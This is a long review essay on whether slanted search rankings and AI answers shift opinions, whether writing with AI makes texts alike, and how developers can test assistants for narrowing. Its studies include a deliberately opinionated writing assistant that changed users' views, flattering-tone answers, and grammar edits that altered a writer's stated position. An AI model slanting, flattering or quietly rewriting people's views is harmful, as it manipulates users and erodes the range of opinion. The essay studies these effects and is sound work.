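People who noticed that search results were slanted moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. In the 2015 US online experiment, VMP was 45% for the 120 people who noticed and 36% for everyone else. Epstein and colleagues found the same pattern in their first answer box experiment but the opposite in their second, where VMP was 12.5% among people who noticed and 44.4% among those who didn't.

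Epstein thinks this happens because search engines train people to trust whatever comes first. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people also trust the top results on questions that have no single right answer. In one experiment he describes, his group put the answers to simple questions at random places in the list, and slanted political results then had less influence.

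The pattern among people who noticed the slant may have a simpler explanation. Someone who reads many pages in favour of Gillard is more likely both to see that they all favour her and to be persuaded by them. When a slanted box appears above balanced results, the people who notice may be those who compared the box with the pages. The researchers didn't randomly assign who would notice, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Measuring the effect of a warning label would require a separate test.

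### Other topics and repeated searches

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) repeated the experiment with 1,137 people on three topics unrelated to candidates. The favoured opinion gained 25.0% more supporters on whether AI is useful or dangerous, 30.9% on fracking, and 17.8% on whether people are born gay or choose to be. On AI, support rose from 124 to 155 of 246 people, about 13 percentage points. The AI and fracking experiments took place in March 2016, when few people had used anything like today's assistants.

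*The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) tested whether repetition increases the effect. In its May 2016 search experiment, undecided Americans looked up Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, whom they knew well. One group searched three times in a row, with results slanted the same way each time. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 14.3% after the first search, 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third. Those percentages imply net gains of 12, 17 and 19 people out of 176, so the third search added only two.

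With a simulated voice assistant and the little-known Australian candidates, VMP rose from 72.1% to 98.6% over three rounds of two answers each. The 98.6% means that support almost doubled, from about 46% to 92%, not that nearly everyone changed sides. Participants answered the same questions about the candidates four times in one sitting, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

### Separating slant from flattery

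A chatbot can influence people through its tone as well as its content. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested the two separately on the topic of ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive information for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic (flattering) tone.

Slanted information had a strong effect on attitudes. Flattery had a smaller, separate effect, so a one-sided answer would keep most of its influence without the flattery. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by either. People who tended to see machines as objective were more easily swayed by slanted information, but those who already trusted AI were less easily swayed, which is hard to explain.

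The researchers registered their plan in advance, an advantage over most of the earlier work. But because every participant got information that favoured one side or the other, the experiment can only compare the two slants. It can't show how far either one moved people compared with a balanced answer.

### What other researchers have found

Epstein and colleagues say the search engine manipulation effect has been fully or partly replicated "multiple times", and cite 13 works. Six are by Epstein's own group, including one about people's willingness to disclose personal information. Another, by outside researchers, examines which news sources Google promotes. The total therefore doesn't show how often outsiders have repeated the experiment.

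Some independent evidence supports the basic effect. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) randomly gave people a list of up to ten results in either the most or the least slanted order, according to the researchers' own score. The score predicted changes in opinion only among people who clicked through to an article, and among them it explained almost half the variation. People chose whether to click, so this group may differ from the rest.

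That finding suggests that a slanted ranking works mainly through the pages people open and has little effect on someone who opens none. By contrast, a reader of an AI answer sees its argument straight away.

Leung and Urminsky's experiments, which used real Google results, also provide independent evidence for the effect. Such influence can be useful. Epstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Ludolph and colleagues in which fuller, clearer information about vaccination in a Google box left people better informed and less sceptical.

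### Little-known candidates and undecided people

The largest effects come from elections that participants knew nothing about. In the US online experiment, vote manipulation power (VMP) was 39% among people unfamiliar with the candidates and 19% among the few who said they knew them. It was 11% in India, and between 12% and 14% after a single search about Trump and Clinton.

Epstein and colleagues reply that a foreign election lets them measure the effect without interference from what people already know. They add that many real voters know little, and that campaigns spend most of their effort on undecided voters. This is a fair defence of the method, but it limits the conclusion. An AI answer is likely to influence people most on subjects they have never thought about, such as a local ballot measure or a new medicine, and much less on a national leader they have watched for years.

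The 2024 study went further and excluded anyone with strong beliefs about the topic. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) studied only people with strong attitudes, who could make as many searches and open as many results as they liked. Real users include both kinds of people, so the average effect across all users would depend on how many have already made up their minds.

### Minutes later, with nothing else to read

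These experiments measured opinion within minutes. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that the effect might be temporary and that changes produced in a laboratory sometimes last only hours. They argued that real users would see the same slant for weeks or months, which might strengthen the effect. The 2025 experiments only partly support this, because all the repetition took place in one session. Epstein and colleagues still list duration among the study's limits and call the point "especially important". A follow-up survey two weeks later would help a great deal in showing whether the effect lasts.

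Participants also had few other sources of information. Kadoodle disabled the links on every page, so they couldn't follow an argument elsewhere, and most of the experiments took place when no campaign was under way. Critics cited by Epstein and colleagues argue that other influences on voters could easily overwhelm slanted search results. Epstein replies that those influences compete with each other, since a candidate can respond to a hostile advert with another advert but can't respond to a ranking that one company controls. The candidate may have no way to counter the ranking itself, but their adverts still reach the same voters.

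If a tenth of voters are undecided, the 3.6-point shift in India comes to about 0.4% of all votes, roughly the low end of the estimated effect of Fox News. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel's arrival in American towns moved 0.4% to 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates. Epstein and Robertson cite this estimate and call it small compared with their own effect, but the Fox figure is a share of all votes, while VMP is the growth in one candidate's support among undecided people.

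### Claims about real elections

Epstein has made claims about real elections that go well beyond what the experiments show. In *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, Epstein (2016) wrote that Google had for years been deciding "upwards of 25 percent of the national elections in the world". In 2023 he testified that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016.

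The 2015 paper has a formula for the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. With 80% online, 10% undecided and a VMP of 25%, W is 2%. With India's VMP of 10.6%, it falls to about 0.8%. Nearly a quarter of national elections end with margins under 3%, according to the paper. A search engine could therefore decide some close elections, but these figures don't show that one has. To decide an election, the rankings would have to favour the same candidate consistently, undecided voters would have to rely on them, and the effect would have to last until they voted.

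The vote totals are just as sensitive to these assumptions. Epstein and colleagues calculate that slanted answers could move 2.9 million votes in a US election with 150 million voters, if 10% are undecided and vote manipulation power (VMP) is 39%. With the 11.5% VMP they found for a single search about Trump and Clinton, the total would be under 0.9 million.

There is a separate dispute over whether Google's results are slanted at all. Epstein and colleagues cite several critics who say they aren't, including Google's Amit Singhal in 2015 and *The Economist* in 2019. Epstein's group collects evidence by recording what thousands of volunteer voters see on their screens. But in 2025 the group wrote that it could not yet measure exactly the extent to which voters see content with the same slant, which is hard to reconcile with a precise count of votes shifted in 2016.

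### Opinion and range can change separately

These experiments measure how strongly a slanted source persuades people who consult few others. They don't measure how often AI answers are slanted, or whether people now encounter fewer views than before. If someone reads one slanted AI answer about a ballot measure instead of one partisan article, they may be just as misled as before, even though their range of sources hasn't narrowed. Reading one fair AI answer instead of three web pages does reduce the number of sources, but the reader may end up with the same opinion.

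We need audits to measure how often AI answers are slanted, but counting one-sided answers isn't enough. Some of the stances that Grossman and colleagues counted in AI Overviews, for example, may have been correct.

The experiments show why it matters whether everyone gets the same slant. In the US online experiment, Gillard ended with 70% support among people whose ranking favoured her and 33% among those whose ranking favoured Abbott. Across both groups she had 51%, close to the 54% among people with a mixed ranking. The opposite slants misled individuals but nearly cancelled out overall. If everyone had seen the ranking that favoured Gillard, there would have been no opposite slant to offset its effect.

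## Do people who write with AI become more alike?

If thousands of people ask the same few models for ideas, arguments or better sentences, their writing may become more alike even as each text improves. Researchers call this homogenization, and most experiments since 2023 have found some of it.

They have found it in very different things, though. Suppose two residents write to a newspaper about a planned nuclear plant:

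| What the letters share | Example | What it means for the range of views |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Both "underscore the importance" of safety | Nothing by itself |
| Structure | Both concede a point, rebut it and conclude | Nothing by itself |
| Ideas | Both discuss waste and accidents, and neither mentions cost | Readers meet fewer arguments |
| Opinions | Both support the plant | Readers meet fewer positions |

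Evidence that texts have similar wording and structure can't establish that their writers' ideas and opinions have narrowed. Two people can write in nearly identical prose while disagreeing, or take the same side for quite different reasons.

### The first experiments

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to write essays on questions such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT further on human feedback to make it more helpful. Whenever a writer pressed the Tab key, the model offered five ways to continue. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions, and the models supplied about a third of the text.

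The researchers gave each of the 300 essays a homogenization score, which is its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic. To compare arguments as well as prose, they had a language model reduce each essay to its key points and measured how much the wording of those points overlapped. The average score was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the rise with InstructGPT, about 8%, was statistically clear. The share of key points that were unique also fell, from 94% to 88% at one similarity threshold for counting two points as the same.

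The added similarity came from InstructGPT's sentences, and the passages writers typed themselves were no more alike than before. A shared tool can evidently put the same points into different people's essays, but this experiment gives no sign that the writers had begun to think alike.

In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) had 36 people brainstorm with ChatGPT and with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic prompts for people who are stuck. Each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. This pattern worries people who care about collective range because no individual would notice a loss. However, the cards are meant to send people in odd directions, so brainstorming with no help might also have produced less variety than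 the cards did.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had people write very short stories. Some writers got no help, some could get one story idea from a language model, and some could get up to five. Six hundred evaluators judged the 293 stories and found those with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But stories by writers who could get one AI idea were 10.7% more similar to each other than stories written without AI.

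The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* describes an awkward incentive for writers. Those who learn that AI makes their stories look more creative have a reason to use it more, but as they do, the stories become less novel as a group. Adventure stories seldom take a position on anything, so these two experiments support a claim about the range of ideas but have little bearing on the range of opinions.

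In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, with or without AI suggestions. (This is a different Agarwal from the one who studied clicks.) The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. Accepting them could change what an essay was about as well as its style, because the assistant tended to suggest pizza and Christmas.

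The best early evidence on opinions comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023). The study gave people a writing assistant that favoured one side of the debate on whether social media is good for society. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026), the experiment had 1,506 participants, and the assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they later reported.

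That is a change in content, and it lasted at least briefly after the writing task. But the researchers deliberately built the lean into the assistant, so the experiment does not show how far ordinary assistants lean or in which directions. As with slanted rankings, the effect on a whole group depends on whether everyone gets the same lean.

### How large is the effect?

Two reviews have pooled the experiments, and their estimates of the effect differ in size. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) found six comparisons of idea diversity, with 1,017 participants. People who worked with AI produced less diverse ideas, with a gap of 0.86 on Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Most researchers would call that large. Leaving out one extreme result reduced the gap to 0.66.

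de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, had far more to work with, 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. They found a small but statistically significant increase in likeness. It was stronger when the task confined people to a narrow set of possible ideas. Their estimate deserves more weight, both because it rests on three times as many studies and because six comparisons can't say much about which tasks matter.

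A difference that is large when measured in standard deviations can still be hard to see in the texts. Similarity scores often vary little between essays, so a small shift in the average can be large relative to that variation. Someone who read all the essays in Padmakumar and He's study would probably not notice the difference between 0.154 and 0.166.

Whether the effect lasts matters more for the claim that people themselves are changing. According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, one group of reviewers looked separately at studies that gave people a new creative task after they had used AI. The similarity seemed to persist in the new task, though the reviewers call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, it would go beyond what Padmakumar and He found, because the later work would contain no AI sentences to explain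 the similarity.

The experiments also test only a few fixed combinations of tasks, tools and users, as *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out. A result for people who all use one model on one prompt may not hold for people who use several models on problems of their own.

### Who supplies the idea

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether it matters when the AI gets involved. They preregistered the main experiment and recruited 644 people, about half of them native English speakers. Each person wrote four metaphors about things like the most boring class they had sat through or the messiest room they had lived in, using the form "It feels like ___. This is because ___."

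One group wrote without AI. A second group first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o and could use, adapt or ignore them. People in the third group wrote their own metaphor, and GPT-4o then offered five explanations for it.

The researchers compared the embedding of each metaphor with the average of all the other metaphors that the same group wrote for the same prompt. Higher numbers mean that the metaphors were more alike:

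| | No AI | AI offered metaphors | AI offered only explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Other writers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became about 9% more alike among native speakers and 13% more alike among non-native speakers when AI supplied them. When AI supplied explanations, the metaphors stayed nearly as varied as without AI. Dong and Yakura conclude that people should supply the ideas and let AI refine the expression.

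The advice is sensible, but the result is less surprising than it looks, because the AI wrote only explanations for the third group, not metaphors. When the researchers included these explanations in the comparison, the third group's answers were clearly more alike than those written without AI, and no more varied than those from people who had been offered whole metaphors.

Dong and Yakura treat this as convergence in expression only, but the sentence that begins "This is because" gives a reason, which is part of the content. Similarly, the writer of a political essay might choose a position and let the assistant explain why it is right. A hundred such essays might preserve the full range of positions but repeat the same few arguments for each.

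The experiment also suggests why people would choose the workflow that most reduces variety across the group. In blind ratings by 351 evaluators, AI ideas raised scores for how apt the metaphors were and how well the explanations worked. AI ideas did little for the novelty and surprise of the best metaphors. On those two measures, they helped native speakers' weakest metaphors most, and among other writers they helped only the weakest.

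The similarity probably starts with the model. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Lennart Meincke, who has studied brainstorming with ChatGPT, as saying that the ideas "all come from the same underlying distribution." Dong and Yakura tried to get around this by giving three language models each participant's background and asking them to answer as that participant. The best of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only about 75% of the diversity of the people who wrote without AI. Raising the randomness setting on another model eventually produced more variety, but by then about one word in seven was gibberish.

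### One assistant or two

If sharing one AI assistant makes people's writing more alike, adding a second might reduce the effect. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*. People wrote two short essays, one argumentative and one creative, with five minutes for each. Some had no AI, some had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and the rest had both at once, each with its own role. For the argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other looked at logic and evidence. The assistants gave brief feedback, so writers couldn't accept whole paragraphs as they could in Padmakumar and He's experiment.

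The average similarity between the essays' key points was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Essays improved by similar amounts with one assistant or two, but people with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

Kumar and colleagues say the pair of assistants preserved diversity, and they may be right. But the difference between one assistant and two was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), and the whole range from lowest to highest is 0.013. Nearly half of the people they recruited failed the checks for attention and length, leaving 247 writers across three groups. The pair differed from the single assistant in the number of voices, the mix of models and the division of roles, so even a clear result wouldn't show which of these had helped.

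### What editing changes

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that editing with AI isn't always safe, though many people would regard it as the safe use because the writer has already decided what to say. They used 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

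On a map of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them farther and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. The models also removed a lot of personal language. When asked for general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by more than half.

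The movement on the map could come from changes in style, such as the missing pronouns. The individual examples are better evidence that meaning changed. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A grammar edit turned this doubt into a forecast, saying that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". If an assistant did this to every sceptical essay, the collection would lose a position that its writers had taken.

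Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. A random 45 of them wrote without AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had the model write much of their text, and the share of neutral essays among them was 69% higher than among people without AI. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays about as varied as those written without it.

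The 69% figure comes from a comparison that wasn't random, because people chose how heavily to use the AI. Those with no firm view on money and happiness may have been the most willing to let it write for them. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem. A neutral essay also isn't necessarily narrow, because it may set out both sides. Each reader would then see more views, even though fewer writers commit to either.

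A similar pattern appears outside the laboratory. The researchers compared reviews of about 9,000 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, each with one review by a person and one that detection software classed as AI-written. Scores in the AI reviews were one point higher on average, and those reviews put less weight on clarity and the significance of the research. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as the cause, but people who hand a review to a chatbot may be more lenient anyway. Even so, the finding concerns what people value in research, which is much closer to a view than word choice is.

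### Essays with the same skeleton

Structure can converge while the number of perspectives grows. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini rewrite 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US Electoral College. They used three prompts. The first simply asked for improvements, the second asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments and rebuttals, and the third told the model to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored every version from 1 to 5 on several features. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets:

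| | Student's essay | Improve | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 2.64 (0.47) | 4.09 (0.22) | 3.99 (0.26) | 4.15 (0.26) |
| Depth of argument | 2.13 (0.27) | 3.04 (0.20) | 3.36 (0.37) | 3.05 (0.19) |
| Range of perspectives | 1.62 (0.51) | 1.97 (0.58) | 3.43 (0.52) | 2.07 (0.62) |

Cohesion, which is how well the paragraphs connect, became far more uniform. With the simplest prompt, the least cohesive third of essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07 and the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12, so the gap between them shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05. Most teachers would welcome this change, and essays can all have clear links between their paragraphs without losing any viewpoints.

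The results on other measures depended on the prompt. Depth of argument became more uniform with two of the prompts and more varied with the one that asked for a stronger argument. That prompt also doubled the score for range of perspectives, as one might expect, since it asked for counterarguments.

Inoshita and colleagues count a wider spread of scores as diversification, but that spread only measures how much the essays differ in the amount of a feature they contain. Two essays that each discuss three viewpoints get the same score whether they discuss the same three or six different ones between them. If the model added one standard counterargument to all 1,375 essays, every essay would contain more views, but the collection would gain at most one. The students also didn't write the prompts or see the results, so despite its title, the study examines how a model changes student essays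 rather than how it affects students' thinking.

### Shared phrasing in scientific papers

Similarity in wording is the easiest kind to measure on a large scale. Kosch and colleagues analysed all 14,262 papers in the proceedings of CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, from 1982 to 2026. They found that some words associated with AI became more common and then declined. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 by 2026. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 1.23.

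They also found that vocabulary became more varied, by 19% on one measure, and present this as evidence against homogenization. This evidence is weak because the measure is calculated separately for each paper. If every author adopted the same larger vocabulary, the papers would become more alike even though the vocabulary in each one became more varied.

A better test is how often different papers share the same four-word phrases. In each year from 2011 to 2020, between 0.37% and 0.41% of these phrases appeared in at least two of that year's sampled papers. The share was between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, then fell to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began before ChatGPT existed and ended when AI writing tools were presumably at their most common, so AI is a poor explanation for it. Papers at this conference, at least, show little sign of lasting convergence, even in wording.

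Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) work out when convergence in wording should happen, in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. They say explicitly that their model covers linguistic form and leaves out meaning, reasoning and perspective. Each author i has a preferred style rᵢ, the language model has a style q, and λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. With a model that stays fixed, the author's style settles at

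aᵢ = (1 − λ)rᵢ + λq

Suppose one author would naturally use the first person in 80% of essays and another in 20%, while the model uses it in 40%. If λ is 0.5, the two authors end up at 60% and 30%, which halves the gap between them from 60 points to 30. If λ is 0.9, they end up at 44% and 38%, and the gap is only 6 points.

In this model, authors become more alike because of the pressure to conform. If everyone feels the same pressure, retraining the AI on what these authors write changes the style they converge on but not the gap between them. With equal weight on both authors, the AI's rate would move from 40% to 50%, and with λ at 0.5 the authors would settle at 65% and 35%, still 30 points apart. Thejaswi and colleagues also show that authors may conform more than is good for everyone, because each gains from sounding clear and fluent but doesn't consider what their own distinctive style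 is worth to others.

### Fewer topics in science

Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed about 41 million research papers. As Abdulhai and colleagues summarise it, AI use is associated with three to five times the output and citations for individual scientists, but a smaller range of topics across science as a whole. The range shrank by a little under 5%. At first, this looks like the real-world confirmation that the experiments need.

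However, the data go back decades, and most of the AI in those papers was earlier kinds of machine learning, used to classify images or predict the shapes of proteins, rather than chatbots. Such tools need a lot of data, so they draw scientists towards questions for which the data already exist. This narrows the range of questions that scientists study as a group. As in the hiring models of algorithmic monoculture, each scientist gains from a choice that harms the group. But the narrowing comes from the choice of research problem, so it is almost no evidence about whether people who write with an assistant, or read AI answers, hold fewer views. Scientists who adopt AI early may also be more productive to begin with, so we can't credit the tools with the whole threefold gap in output.

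### When AI ideas made a group more varied

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment in which AI made people's ideas more varied. The researchers asked 844 people for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, people ranked example ideas. In the control group, all the examples came from earlier participants. In other groups, a few or many of them came from ChatGPT, with or without a label. Each answer then became an example for the next people in the same group, in chains of 20.

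Ashkinaze and colleagues found that groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set of ideas than the control group, whether or not the AI ideas were labelled. The effect was modest, at 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Seeing only a few AI ideas made little or no difference. The groups' ideas were no more creative on average.

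The control group's behavior probably explains the result. People who saw only one another's ideas became more alike as each chain went on, but this did not happen when many AI ideas were included. ChatGPT seems to have kept adding outside ideas to a group that was settling on the same few.

In the experiments by Padmakumar and He and by Dong and Yakura, people without AI worked independently, while in this one they looked at what others had written. So the same kind of AI suggestion can make ideas less varied when people work independently and more varied when they are already copying from each other. Most writing outside a laboratory falls somewhere between the two. The AI in this experiment, a version of ChatGPT that is now very old, also only supplied ideas for people to read and did not write for them.

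### From what people read to what they write

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who had AI available while they wrote. The worry about AI answers is different, because someone may read a summary and then write without AI. Melumad and Yun (2025) studied that case in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*. In experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total, people learned about a topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else.

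People who had read the AI summary put less effort into their advice. It was shorter, less original and more similar from person to person, and other people were less likely to say they would follow it. These differences remained when the summary and the links contained the same core facts. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that a summary has already combined the information, while people who open several pages have to work out for themselves how it fits together, and different people do this differently.

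Of the experiments on likeness, this one comes closest to the question of what AI answers do to their readers. It connects how people search with the range of ideas they later pass on. Participants wrote the advice themselves, so an assistant's sentences can't account for the overlap as they could in the co-writing experiments. Some of the overlap may simply reflect length, because people who write less tend to keep the obvious points and drop the unusual ones, but a reader of the advice would miss the unusual points either way.

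Gardening is also a subject where people mostly want to know what works, so less varied advice about when to plant tomatoes could mean that everyone has learned the right answer, although the recipients' lack of enthusiasm suggests otherwise. Nobody in these experiments had to take a side. To find out whether AI summaries similarly narrow opinions, researchers would need to repeat the design with a topic like nuclear power and count the positions and arguments people give when they can no longer see the summary.

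## How a developer can test an assistant for narrowing

A company that runs an AI assistant could repeat the gardening experiment with a topic like nuclear power far more easily than outside researchers could. It can choose who sees an AI answer, log every page the model reads, and ask thousands of users what they remember. A full test for narrowing would have four stages, starting with the cheapest:

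| Stage | Inputs | Measure | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers alone | Two opposing wordings and a neutral one for each question, repeated | Positions and sources in each answer | Flag an answer that explains fewer of the other side's points than a results page does, or fewer than half as many as the neutral answer |
| 2. Many users | Real wordings and different user profiles | How alike the answers are, and how many positions reach the whole group | Flag a question if the group gets fewer positions than from results pages, or if a user's profile predicts which side they get |
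| 3. Behaviour | A random group of users without AI answers | Distinct sources opened, follow-up questions, views recalled | Pass only if the data rule out a drop of more than 5% in sources or views |
| 4. Months | The same people surveyed repeatedly, with and without AI answers | Collective range, and how much AI text comes back as a source | Investigate if the gap between the groups grows in two successive surveys |

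The thresholds are judgment calls. The developer should write them down before collecting data, because a drop of 8% is easy to call small once the results are in.

### Sorting the questions first

A wide range of positions is desirable only on contested questions. People outside the company should therefore classify the questions as contested or settled before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss a bad result by deciding afterward that the question was settled.

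If a question has one right answer, the assistant should reach the same conclusion when the question is worded in opposing ways. For example, it should say that vaccines don't cause autism whether the user asks for evidence that they do or evidence that they don't. The score is the share of question pairs for which both answers are correct, with no credit for presenting extra positions. Developers need to split mixed questions, such as whether nuclear power is safe, into their factual and value parts.

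### Stage 1: the same question from both sides

Take "caffeine health benefits" and "caffeine health risks", with "caffeine health effects" as the neutral version. Suppose that independent doctors list ten points an informed reader should know, five benefits and five risks. The developer asks each question ten times over several days, in new sessions with memory switched off, and saves ordinary results pages for the same wordings. All the numbers here are invented:

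| Average number of points explained | "Benefits" query | "Risks" query | Neutral query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits in the AI answer (out of 5) | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Risks in the AI answer (out of 5) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Other side's points in the first three search excerpts | 1.0 | 1.5 | – |

The benefits wording passes because people who use it learn 2.0 of the five risks, more than half of the 3.5 in the neutral answer and twice as many as in the search excerpts. The risks wording fails because people who use it learn only 1.0 of the benefits, less than a third of the neutral figure and fewer than the excerpts offer. A developer who tested only the benefits query would have missed this failure.

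The rule doesn't require equal space for both sides, because someone with a heart condition who asks about caffeine's risks mostly needs to hear about risks. But a point should count only if the answer explains it, because one-sided answers in Leung and Urminsky's experiment shifted beliefs even when they included brief caveats.

Sources need a separate comparison. Suppose every answer cites eight domains. Two answers to the same question share four of them, for a Jaccard overlap of 4/12, or 0.33. A "benefits" answer and a "risks" answer share only one, for an overlap of 1/15, or 0.07. The first figure shows how much the sources change by chance. Without it, the developer might attribute ordinary variation to the wording. That variation can be large. Tannenbaum compared the pages that the same product cited for the same question on two successive days and found an average overlap of 0.33.

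Developers can also find out whether the search software or the model is leaving a source out. Tannenbaum treats the chance that an answer cites a page as the chance that the page reaches the model, multiplied by the chance that the model then cites it. Suppose 10% of answers cite a heart charity's page. The search software might find the page 20% of the time and the model cite it in half of those cases, or the software might always find it and the model cite it 10% of the time. Outsiders see 10% either way, but the developer can tell from its logs which part to fix.

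### What OpenAI and Anthropic already publish

AI companies' published tests of political balance come closest to Stage 1. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, mostly from US politics and culture. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. A version of GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias. One kind, "asymmetric coverage", is emphasising one side or leaving out others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one.

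OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount in answers to charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly charged conservative ones did. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but "all responses" includes recipes and computer code. If only 1% of responses were about politics, up to 1% of those could be biased.

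The five versions are sometimes different questions. On family values, the charged liberal version is about why conservatives "weaponize" them, while the neutral version is "Are young moms happy?" This matters less when the grader scores each answer separately, as OpenAI's does. A test that compares answers needs wordings that differ only in which side they favour.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 matched pairs of opposing requests, which combine 150 topics with nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or evaluating evidence. A model counts as even-handed if it gives both sides similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

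A model could get a perfect even-handedness score by writing equally one-sided essays for two users on opposite sides, but each user would read only one of them. Anthropic's separate score for acknowledging opposing perspectives is more relevant to narrowing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 35% on it. The low score is partly appropriate, because many of the requests were for persuasion. A developer testing for narrowing could calculate the same score for just the tasks where users ask a question or want evidence evaluated.

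More recent scores leave little room for improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3% of pairs, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, says in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that Anthropic has since reported 99% for its Claude 5.5 models. The site tested two of those models on 36 pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed 34 to 36 of the pairs. Even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so a test this small can detect a serious slant but can't confirm a score of 99%.

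The graders are another weakness, because two models can agree and both be wrong. In the 2025 test, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Yet according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

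People can judge the answers instead. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. But people can also misjudge, since a committed partisan may see bias in a fair answer. A sensible compromise is to have a model grade every answer and have people with different politics check several hundred of them without being told how the user worded the question.

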